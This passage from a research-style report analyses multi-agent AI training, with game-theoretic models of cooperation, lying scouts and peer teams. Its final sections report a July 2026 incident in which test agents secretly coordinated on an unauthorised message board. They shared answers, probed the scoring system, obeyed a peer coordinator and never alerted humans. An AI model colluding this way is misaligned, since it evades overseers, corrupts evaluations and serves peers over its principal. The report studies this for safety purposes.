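| Commentary score (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Questions to the engine per task | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The verbal version and the version with internal tokens used similarly varied strategies for the first 30% of training. After about 40%, only the version with internal tokens developed new ones. Harini and colleagues suggest this was because the engine returned the same kind of text summary however the model used it, so more elaborate questioning didn't help.

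The 62% to 76% figure shouldn't be applied to teams of language models, because a language-model subagent, unlike a chess engine, can explain a move or name a source when asked. The study does show that reinforcement learning can make a model habitually defer to its subagent, even on tasks where deferring lowers its score, although neither the reward nor the prompt called for it.

Prompted models can accept false reports and reject correct ones. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a false claim when it came from a peer but accepted it when it was presented as a subagent's result. A verifier that quoted the original source prevented this error. In *Lost in Delegation*, one orchestrator rejected a subagent's correct finding that a novel came out in 2016 because it recalled the year as 2022.

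Training a separate checker may not solve the problem. Zhang warns that a checker from the same model family as the agents it checks can drift along with them until its verdicts carry little information. A fixed external test, such as Lean, avoids this where one exists.

### Reconciling conflicting reports

SwarmBench also graded the process, using a language model to score how well each orchestrator split the work, delegated it and combined the results. Orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining the results, and weaker models had particular trouble with it.

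Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems but gives it little practice at choosing among other agents' solutions. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds training prompts that contain a problem and several candidate solutions, and rewards the model for a correct final answer.

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that training helps. Its small aggregator, trained with reinforcement learning, beat both majority voting and the same kind of aggregation without training. It was better at recovering correct answers that only a minority of the solutions had reached. It also did well with solutions from a stronger model than the one that produced its training data, so it hadn't just learned the patterns of one source.

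These aggregators work on problems where they can check each argument for mistakes or solve the problem themselves. An orchestrator with two different revenue figures for the same company can do neither, so it has to judge which source is better or send a subagent back to look. The closest evidence for that situation is WideSeek-R1, where only the trained team kept improving with more subagents.

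### Sharing resources

PARL, MATPO and WideSeek-R1 do not reward leaving files, machines or bandwidth free for other agents. E³-Orch penalises token use, which teaches economy but not how to share scarce resources.

In Anthropic's large projects, the harness removed most of the need for agents to share resources. For the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, each statement had its own file, so agents rarely had to edit the same one. In the run with 1,000 agents, separate machines kept the agents from interfering with one another.

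Without such arrangements, agents can do very badly. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. A shared reward in an environment like this would punish flooding because it hurts every agent's jobs.

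### Skills that delegation seldom requires

An orchestrator assigns work to its subagents without bargaining, since a subagent can't demand terms or leave to work for another orchestrator. Subagents also don't need to make credible promises, because they have nothing to gain by breaking them.

Subagents have little chance to build reputations because most exist for a single rollout and start with an empty context. An agent that did careless work earlier therefore looks the same as one that did excellent work.

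Subagents often make mistakes, but with a shared reward they have nothing to gain by misleading the orchestrator. Detecting honest mistakes mostly requires checking facts, while detecting self-interested deception also requires working out the other agent's goals and which facts it has reason to hide. With individual rewards, however, a subagent whose reward depends on a judge's rating could gain by overstating its work.

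Agents also rarely refuse a counterpart. A subagent that turns down a reasonable assignment usually lowers the team's score, so training discourages refusal. Porchestra's subagents can ask for a different tool or a narrower goal, but they still do so on behalf of the same principal.

A model may still learn some of these skills from human writing or other parts of its training, but training on delegation does little to reward them.

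### Agents as tools and agents as equals

In August 2026, Anthropic published a set of experiments in which agents dealt with one another as peers. Some of these experiments, including a pricing game and a test with conflicting instructions, concern rivalry more than teamwork. None isolates the effect of orchestration training, because they compare Claude models that differ in many ways, not the same model with and without that training.

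Anthropic has generally found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and a defined result. They struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody is clearly in charge. An orchestrator decides when a subagent starts, what it sees and when its work is good enough. A peer keeps working while other agents do, so it may change a file that another agent relies on, and if the two disagree, neither can simply overrule the other.

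The number of relationships also grows much faster among peers than under an orchestrator. An orchestrator with 79 subagents manages 79 relationships, while 80 peers form 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs.

Peers can do very well when they share a goal and the work is easy to divide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares single agents with teams of peers and with an orchestrator that starts subagents. All the peers saw the full task and had the same tools, although one served as lead. On BrowseComp, ten peers scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. Anthropic calculated that they were 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. The orchestrator with subagents scored 2.8 points more than that agent.

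On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, five peers reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. The orchestrator with subagents was mostly slower than the peers but ended with the highest score. The teams used more tokens to gain this speed. Each agent had its own limit of one million tokens, so five agents could use five times as many as one.

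### Eighty agents build a game

Peers had much more trouble with a project whose parts depended on one another. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. The groups worked for 12 hours.

Anthropic tracked two measures. One was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the agents merged into the main version. The other was code sharing, or how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, weighted toward the files the agent had contributed to most.

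The share of merged changes fell as the groups grew, most steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share of merged changes with a relatively large amount of shared code. If developers rewarded merged changes alone, agents could earn high scores for teamwork by avoiding one another.

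All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players. It made little difference to tell the agents which teams to form, or to name one agent chief executive and tell the rest to take assignments from it. The second result suggests that giving one agent formal authority is not enough when the others are still long-lived peers working on connected code.

### Deciding whom to believe

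To test whether models notice an unreliable source, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. The agent relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and Anthropic did not warn the agent that this could happen. Because the reports overlapped, the lies would eventually contradict an honest report.

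As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy dropped to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to what an agent with perfect knowledge of the sources would have achieved.

This kind of lying is still easy to detect. The scout followed a script, so it never built up trust before an important lie or changed its story after the agent began to treat its reports as unreliable.

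Anthropic's experiment with scattered facts tests the opposite problem, whether agents will listen to a lone colleague who is right. Groups of four had to let one member's private information overturn what the other three believed, and only Mythos 5 managed this most of the time. Making a model more trusting across the board would help it on this task but make it easier for the lying scout to fool, and making it more suspicious would have the reverse effect.

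Human institutions handle this partly by keeping track of sources. They give less weight to a witness who has a stake in the outcome, for example, and still listen to a reviewer who disagrees. Agents that meet for the first time in an empty context have no such records.

### Identical agents, identical choices

Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, even when they have thousands of options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents for short stories with no guidance on the subject, they repeatedly submitted one called "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

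In another test, each agent in a group had to create something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents also settled on the same strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They all defected at the same time, which cut their rewards.

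Such uniformity undermines one of the main benefits of a team, because a majority vote among agents with the same blind spot can make a mistake look well supported. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different models.

An orchestrator can prevent much of this by giving each subagent a different brief. It can name the branches, divide up the projects and send each searcher to a different source. The subagents then don't have to work out for themselves how to avoid making the same choices as their copies.

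## Why shared reward reveals little about behaviour under conflicting interests

An orchestrator can tell its own subagents what to do, but it has no authority over an agent that works for someone else, such as a supplier's sales agent. A model may have worked well with teammates in thousands of rollouts, but those teammates shared its reward, so this is little evidence that it will cooperate with an agent whose interests conflict with its own.

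The argument against this expectation starts from the reward. When all the agents share one reward, anything that helps a teammate do its part also raises the agent's own score. An agent may help because it helps everyone, because it wants the score, or because the teammate has been helpful, and it earns the same reward in each case. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to differences in reward, so the reward doesn't favour any of these motives over the others. They lead to different actions only when one agent's gain can be another's loss, and a common-payoff setting never presents that choice. (Words like "motive" here describe patterns of behaviour and imply nothing about feelings.)

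### Three agents that look alike in a team

Three hypothetical agents differ in when they help others. A helper assists any agent it deals with, however much it loses by doing so. A loyalist acts only to improve its own principal's results. A reciprocator helps agents that cooperate with it and stops when they don't.

If a teammate asks for a second look at some figures, the helper, the loyalist and the reciprocator will all check them. The helper does it for the teammate, the loyalist because the principal gets a better answer, and the reciprocator because the teammate has been doing its share of the work. If a supplier's agent asks for the highest price the principal would pay, the helper reveals the price, the loyalist refuses or misleads the agent, and the reciprocator might offer the figure in exchange for the supplier's lowest price.

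*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) makes the same point about copies of one model. An agent that helps a copy because it cares about its group should keep helping when their rewards are opposed, whereas one that helps only because they share goals should stop once those goals diverge.

In a common-payoff setting, agents have identical preferences, so they win or lose together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish identical preferences from symmetric ones. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves have symmetric preferences, but they are rivals if only one can win. People seldom have identical preferences, since even players on one football team may care who scores. Developers, however, can easily give several AI agents exactly the same goal, and Hammond and colleagues think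 common-payoff settings will most likely arise when a single principal uses several agents for one task.

Team training does rule out some agents. Teammates make mistakes, and a reciprocator that took mistakes for bad faith would withhold help and lower the team's score. If it did so in 2% of tasks, it would have only a 13% chance (0.98^100) of getting through 100 tasks without withholding help, whereas a helper would never withhold it. Training can therefore remove reciprocators that retaliate against mistakes, along with lazy and spiteful agents. A reciprocator that forgives honest mistakes would survive, because its teammates never give it a reason to retaliate.

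### The same agents in a prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma shows the difference exactly. Each agent either cooperates or defects, and the table lists the agent's own payoff first and the other agent's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that counts only its own payoff should defect, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two such agents get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

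Suppose each agent values an outcome at (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times the sum of both payoffs. This simplifies to its own payoff plus w times the other's. At w = 0 the agent counts only its own payoff, and at w = 1 it counts both equally.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperating | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Value of defecting | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator only if 3 + 3w > 5, so w must exceed 2/3. It is the better reply to a defector only if 5w > 1 + w, so w must exceed 1/4.

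Agents with weights between 1/4 and 2/3 each want to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. At w = 1/2, for example, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and mutual cooperation 4.5, while cooperating with a defector yields 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5. These payoffs make the game Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Moderate concern for the other agent can therefore lead to a contest over which of them gives way.

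Team training corresponds to w = 1 because it rewards the sum of the agents' payoffs. Cooperating earns the team 6 instead of 5 if the other agent cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if it defects. However, a model trained this way does not necessarily learn to give the other agent's payoff full weight.

An agent trained on a shared reward need not care about its teammate's payoff. In training, both agents receive the team's total, S, as their payoff, so an agent that puts weight w on its teammate's payoff values the outcome at S + wS = (1 + w)S. It ranks outcomes in the same order whether w is 0, 1/2 or 1, so a completely selfish agent and a completely impartial one would make the same choice in every rollout. The training shows that the agent pursues the team's total when that total is its own reward, but not what it would do if the payoffs were separate.

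No single value of w describes the reciprocator, because it cooperates with a cooperator, which requires w above 2/3, and defects against a defector, which requires w below 1/4. A test that measured a model's concern for others as a single number would therefore miss this disposition.

### When even a conflict doesn't separate them

Repeated play can make a loyalist look like a reciprocator. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, for a total of 30, so a loyalist that thinks ahead will cooperate. If it knows which round is the last, it can defect only in that round and earn 32.

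Cooperation between copies of a model is also ambiguous, because a selfish agent might cooperate if it reasons that a copy will probably make the same choice. If it thinks their choices will match with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. On this reasoning, cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether such reasoning is sound, but an agent that followed it could cooperate with its copies and exploit everyone else.

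Perrault and Wilder propose experiments that change one possible reason for cooperating at a time. A researcher can vary whether the other agent, or future partners, will learn what the model did. If the model helps less when they won't, it was helping at least partly for the sake of its reputation or a favour in return. The researcher can also let the model give the other agent something that is unlikely to bring a return, such as more of the tasks that agent prefers.

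Another experiment is to describe the other agent to the model in two ways that make no practical difference, such as calling it a "continuation" or a "fork" of the model when either would duplicate its whole context. If the model treats the two differently, usefulness can't explain the difference, which suggests that the model cares about the other agent itself. If it treats them alike, the test is inconclusive, because the model may care about both equally. Experimenters can also vary how useful the other agent could be to the model. A model that cooperates for advantage should then change how much it helps, so if it keeps helping just as much, advantage is probably not the reason.

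In Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM 5.3 gave more to unrelated models if future partners would see their choices. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every counterpart, and whether future partners would see its choices made little difference. Models that all work well in a team can thus have different reasons for cooperating. Perrault and Wilder warn that a change in framing can alter current models' behaviour dramatically, so these results may not predict what the models would do in other settings.

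### What the theory of teams leaves out

Economists have long treated teams as a special case. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner study how to provide information and allocate it among people who share interests and beliefs. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) describes a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. He places team theory between the study of individual decisions and game theory.

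Suppose a delivery company has one agent that knows the traffic and plans the routes, and another that knows the orders and loads the vans. Team theory covers what each should tell the other and what rule each should follow with the information it has. It doesn't cover whether the first agent would exaggerate the traffic to get an easier schedule, because it assumes the agents have the same interests, which gives the first agent no reason to exaggerate.

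This theory covers most of what an orchestrator learns: how to split a task, what to put in a brief and how long a report should be. These are questions about decisions and information, and they can be very hard even when everyone is honest, as the groups that failed to pool their scattered facts showed.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, similarly distinguish vertical from horizontal coordination. Vertical coordination is between a principal and the agent that should serve it, and the main task is to align the agent with the principal's wishes. Horizontal coordination involves several principals whose preferences all count, so bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment matter much more. For example, a purchasing agent and a sales agent must still negotiate a price even if each is perfectly aligned with its own principal.

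Hammond and colleagues classify the ways in which groups of agents can fail by the agents' goals and by whether they ought to cooperate:

| Failure | Situation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The agents have the same goal | Their actions don't fit together |
| Conflict | Their goals differ but overlap | They miss an outcome that would be better for one and no worse for the others |
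| Collusion | They ought to compete or stay independent | They cooperate when they shouldn't, often at someone else's expense |

Joint training on a team score directly targets miscoordination, but even this benefit may depend on agents working with familiar partners. In one of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on US driving rules moved right for emergency vehicles, and one trained on Indian rules moved left. Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations. Without this training, the same models failed in only two. The trained models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through but had learned different conventions.

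Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others. But conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent can also pursue its principal's interests more effectively at others' expense.

A high w isn't always desirable, because it can lead to collusion. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, who cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Two agents with w = 1 would both keep prices high, and their customers would pay more. The weight covers only the two players, so an agent that is generous to its counterpart may still harm people outside the game.

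### How a conflict of interest limits communication

When interests differ, the sender of a message may gain by misleading the receiver. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can still get through when nobody can check the messages and sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Suppose a contractor's agent knows the right budget for a project, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. The client's agent sets the budget after receiving one message. The client wants exactly the right budget, and the contractor wants somewhat more. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, set out the standard version of the model, in which θ is the right budget as a fraction of the million, a is the budget chosen and b is the contractor's bias:

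Contractor's payoff = −(θ + b − a)²

Client's payoff = −(θ − a)²

If b is zero, the contractor's agent can report the exact figure and the client's agent can adopt it. If b is 1/20, the contractor wants $50,000 extra, and the client's agent can no longer rely on exact reports. A contractor's agent that expected the client's agent to believe every figure would add $50,000. If the client's agent learned to subtract $50,000, the contractor's agent would add $100,000.

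Vaguer messages can still be credible. The contractor's agent might report only whether the right budget is low, medium or high, and the client's agent would then choose the middle of that range. For this to be stable, a contractor whose figure lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two resulting budgets. If θ₁ is that boundary, and θ₀ and θ₂ are the outer ends of the two ranges, its ideal budget must lie halfway between their midpoints:

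θ₁ + b = (θ₀ + 2θ₁ + θ₂) / 4

Rearranging gives θ₂ − θ₁ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + 4b, so each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length x, they fill the interval when Nx + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since x must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. At b = 1/20 this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three distinct messages can carry information. With three ranges, the boundaries are 2/15 and 7/15, or about $133,000 and $467,000.

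| Contractor's bias | Most messages that can carry information | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 1/20 ($50,000) | 3 | about $126,000 |
| 1/10 ($100,000) | 2 | about $176,000 |
| 1/4 ($250,000) or more | none | about $289,000 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error when the agents communicate as well as the model allows. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the client's agent learns nothing and always chooses $500,000.

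Even a small conflict of interest can do disproportionate harm to both sides. The contractor wants only $50,000 extra, but the client typically misses the right budget by $126,000. The contractor's average loss, in the model's squared units, is more than seven times what it would be if its agent always reported the truth and the client's agent believed it.

Concern for the other side would help only a little if just one agent had it. If the contractor's agent gave the client's payoff full weight (w = 1), its preferred budget would lie halfway between the two sides' ideals. Its effective bias would fall from 1/20 to 1/40, and the limit would rise from three messages to four. If the client's agent still served only the client, it would have to discount the messages it received. Full disclosure becomes possible again if both agents have w = 1, because they then want the same budget. Training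 in a team covers only cases where interests are identical.

Crawford and Sobel's general result still holds, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects its proof. Identical interests make full disclosure possible but don't guarantee it. Two parties with the same interests can still get stuck in an equilibrium where one sends meaningless messages and the other ignores them (*Signaling Games*, 2007). Team training can move agents out of this equilibrium by rewarding a shared language.

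The limits of three messages and no messages apply when one informed agent sends a single message that can't be verified. *Signaling Games* also describes situations where more information gets through. A contractor with a similar bias on two projects may be able to say credibly which one needs more money, even if it can't credibly state either amount. Consulting a second informed agent can help if both have small biases. Documents that the contractor can't fake also help, because failing to show them looks suspicious. Blume and colleagues found that even random transmission errors can help, and can make some communication possible at biases between 1/4 and 1/2.

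### Promises and penalties

The contractor in the model would be better off if its agent could commit to honesty before learning the right budget. Once the agent knows the budget, it gains by exaggerating it. This is a commitment problem, a failure to cooperate because a promise isn't credible. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) distinguishes such problems from information problems, in which one side lacks facts the other has. A commitment problem can remain even when both sides have all the facts.

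In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both agents know all the payoffs, so explaining the game better wouldn't change their choices. Dafoe and colleagues show how a conditional commitment would solve it. If one agent can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other has to choose between mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 1, so it will cooperate even if it is selfish.

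A penalty for defecting can also produce cooperation. If an agent loses f whenever it defects, a selfish agent gets 5 − f rather than 3 by defecting against a cooperator. It therefore prefers to cooperate once f is greater than 2, which is also enough to make it cooperate with a defector. Concern for the other agent lowers the penalty needed, so an agent with w = 1/2 cooperates with a cooperator for any f above 0.5. With a penalty of 3, agents of every weight from 0 to 1 cooperate, so we again cannot infer anything about w from their behaviour.

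Subagents with a shared reward have no reason to break promises to each other, so they don't need contracts, reputations or a trading platform's rules to enforce them. Agents from different companies may have to rely on these, and training with a shared reward gives a model no practice at using them.

Private information makes this harder. An agent may not know whether its counterpart is a helper, a loyalist or a reciprocator, and a loyalist has good reason to present itself as something else. Dafoe and colleagues discuss one remedy, costly signals, which are actions that an insincere agent would lose too much by imitating. For example, a supplier could offer a large refund for late delivery, which would cost an unreliable supplier much more than a reliable one.

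### Skills that carry over

The argument so far concerns an agent's willingness to cooperate, but team training can also teach an agent a good deal about how to cooperate. An agent that writes clear requests, keeps track of what others know and notices misunderstandings will find it easier to reach a deal with a stranger. Many negotiations fail even though a deal would have benefited both sides, and better communication would save some of them. Dafoe and colleagues count understanding and communication among the main capabilities that cooperation requires, whether interests are identical or mixed.

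But these abilities serve selfish ends equally well. An agent that can infer what its counterpart knows can supply missing information or exploit the gap. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to separate learning to cooperate from learning to coerce and compete.

Better reasoning can even prevent cooperation. If both agents in the ten-round game are instead selfish, and each knows that the other will reason carefully, neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. Agents that reason less far ahead might cooperate for most of the game and earn much more.

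### Whether helpfulness carries over

A more serious objection is that training may instil a habit even if the reward doesn't require it. A model that has helped other agents in millions of rollouts, without ever having to check whom they worked for, might help any agent it meets. A model that helped only agents on its own side would have earned the same reward, but reinforcement learning starts from a model that human writing and earlier training have already shaped, and it may strengthen whichever disposition is easiest to learn from there.

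There is some evidence that habits learned in team training carry over to other settings. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to work independently but coordinated through a hidden message board. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to one another. If so, this training affected behaviour well outside the teams it was meant for.

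The message-board incident is evidence that team training can affect behaviour elsewhere. But the agents were working on the same kind of task and could all use what the others found, so their interests largely agreed. The incident doesn't show what they would have done if helping another agent had meant failing their own task. It also shows that training may spread unwelcome habits. An agent that defers to any other agent could reveal its principal's secrets as readily as it shares its notes.

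A helpful disposition can also be inconsistent, as Fable 5's was in Malenfant's experiments. Researchers can test whether team training produces a disposition that persists when interests conflict. The most direct way would be to run the same mixed-motive tests on one model before and after team training, with everything else unchanged.

### Mixed motives inside a company

Another objection is that if good colleagues are often fair negotiators, good subagents might be too. People learn to cooperate at work, and many bring what they learn there to dealings with customers and competitors.

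People who work together rarely all share the same payoff. Colleagues compete for promotions, departments fight over budgets, and employees may hide mistakes from their managers. Someone who stays honest and helpful despite this has resisted some temptation, which is evidence about how they will behave elsewhere. A subagent trained only on a shared reward has never faced such a temptation.

Agents in some AI teams have partly conflicting interests. Rewards for individual contributions can create rivalry between subagents, and a company may give its sales agent and its credit-control agent conflicting targets. Behaviour in these teams would reveal more about how agents handle such conflicts, provided that they could have gained at one another's expense and had a realistic chance of getting away with it.

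The number of principals is therefore only a rough guide to whether agents' interests conflict. Two agents of one company may be rivals, while two self-driving cars with different owners have almost the same interest in avoiding a crash. Agents' behaviour reveals their motives only if their payoffs differ enough.

### How strong the conclusion can be

The argument leaves open how team-trained agents will treat outsiders, and it should not be read as a prediction that they will defect. They may turn out to be helpers, loyalists, reciprocators or something less consistent, and even loyalists will cooperate when that serves their principals.

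Dafoe and colleagues point out that two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how the players rank the outcomes, and that the vast majority of these games contain some common interest. Most real dealings between companies offer both sides something to gain. Loyal agents can secure much of that gain through contracts and repeated business, as loyal human employees do.

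Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being a loyalist, a 30% chance of being a reciprocator and a 20% chance of being a helper. The model then completes 10,000 team tasks and never fails to help. This record is good evidence that the model is competent. But if all three dispositions were equally likely to produce it, the developer's probabilities for them should stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

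Now suppose the model plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger that it expects to cooperate. It can gain 5 by defecting, and nobody will find out. A loyalist would defect. A helper would cooperate, and so would a reciprocator, because it expects the stranger to cooperate. If the model takes the payoffs seriously and cooperates, the probabilities become 0% for the loyalist, 60% for the reciprocator and 40% for the helper. A real test would be less decisive, because the model might recognise it as a test or behave differently if the same game were described another way. But even a noisy test would help distinguish the three types, which another 10,000 team tasks would not.

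## When agents cooperate with agents outside their team

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were each supposed to take a security test alone contacted one another and acted together outside their tasks. They had no shared assignment, and the test scored each agent only on its own task, so the incident is evidence about whether habits from team training spread to agents that haven't been put in a team. It doesn't show how they would treat agents working for someone else, because they all had the same principal.

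### OpenAI's diagnosis

In the incident, the agents used an improvised message board instead of the official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes this kind of communication began as generalisation from training with the tool. On this account, the model learned through teamwork that working with other agents helps, and then looked for other agents when it had no team.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning its models had written during training and found rare cases of agents improvising ways to communicate, even when it had not enabled the tool. Typically, an agent left a note in storage that other agents could reach, often just as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present, and began exchanging messages there, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In OpenAI's illustration, an agent posts its answer to one test question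 and asks for the answer to another.

According to this diagnosis, the behaviour came from team training, and later rewards made it worse. The evidence is much better for the second claim.

### What the training review measured

OpenAI measured unauthorised communication over one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

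The rise is consistent with rewards during the run strengthening the behaviour. But we can't tell from the flat overall rate where the behaviour came from, because the behaviour was already present when the measurements began. It could have come from team training, earlier rewards, or the many examples in human writing of people leaving each other notes.

To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and compare how often each improvised a communication channel. It reports no such comparison. Other kinds of cheating also increased over the training runs that led to the incident. The serious cases may have become more common because the model was getting better at finding shortcuts in general, including using another agent's answers.

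The model had also been in training while an earlier unauthorised message board existed, so it may have learned to use such boards through direct practice, with little need to generalise from the official tool.

OpenAI gave three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, access to the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that the behaviour's origins in training were outside their remit. They mention reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Those companies may also train their models for teamwork, or the behaviour may have a more general cause.

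One argument for OpenAI's account is that individual rewards can teach an agent to ask for help but give it much less reason to help others. An agent scores higher when it receives an answer, but it gains nothing by giving one unless it gets something back.

If training compares each score with the group's average, helping other agents can even reduce what the helper learns from its own success. When only one of four rollouts succeeds, that success has an advantage of +0.75. If the successful agent shares its answer and all four succeed, every advantage is zero and training reinforces nothing. OpenAI has not disclosed which algorithm it used. A shared team reward directly rewards helping, so it is easier to explain why agents help freely if they have had team training.

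### How the agents reasoned about helping

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents taking the test joined the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents mostly shared information freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. The investigators saw only a few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding, although agents did prefer work that might also help them.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but might produce information useful to others. Certain agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little of their computing budget left. One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about wasting its chance. Others urged it on, and it agreed after reasoning that the value of its own run was "maybe already near zero". Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and then decided that fairness required it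 to keep its word. The investigators could not confirm that it took part.

Other agents refused to take part, including one that judged the group's activity malicious. Another vetoed a peer's proposal to email a real person, and the peer dropped the idea. The agent that had invented one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high for a small benefit to the group. But ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the incident joined its main unauthorised project.

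The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so these findings may overstate how altruistic or well organised the agents were.

### Taking orders from a peer

The group came to resemble an orchestrator with subagents. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, although the investigators consider this estimate uncertain. The agents it chose often delegated parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment traceable to this coordinator.

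It partly inherited its position. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board handed its accumulated work to this successor, which had a larger computing budget. The agents had started out completely separate, although one of the investigators recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* thinking beforehand that a single agent might have launched several subagents.

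The July coordinator resembled an orchestrator but lacked an orchestrator's authority. A subagent that follows its orchestrator's brief normally serves the principal, because the principal has put the orchestrator in charge. The coordinator was just another agent taking the test. It could offer other agents useful information, but it had no right to change what OpenAI had asked them to do.

Many agents followed such assignments anyway. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." Another agent recognised that the group's activity was outside the intended scope but continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

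The agents were disloyal to their principal, even though they were helping its other agents. OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do alone, so even harmless help would have spoiled the measurement. A loyal agent would have stayed within its task and reported the message board if it could. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if their peers were the proper authority.

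Team training gives a model little practice at checking who authorised a request. A subagent that stops its search to check a figure for a teammate usually helps the team. If the same request comes from an agent outside the team, the subagent should first consider whether its own principal would want it to comply. OpenAI plans to change its training in response to the incident.

### Reward, persistence and self-interest

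Many agents clearly turned to the board because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents' stated reasons also point to reward-seeking. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the main project during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

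| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the scoring system | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

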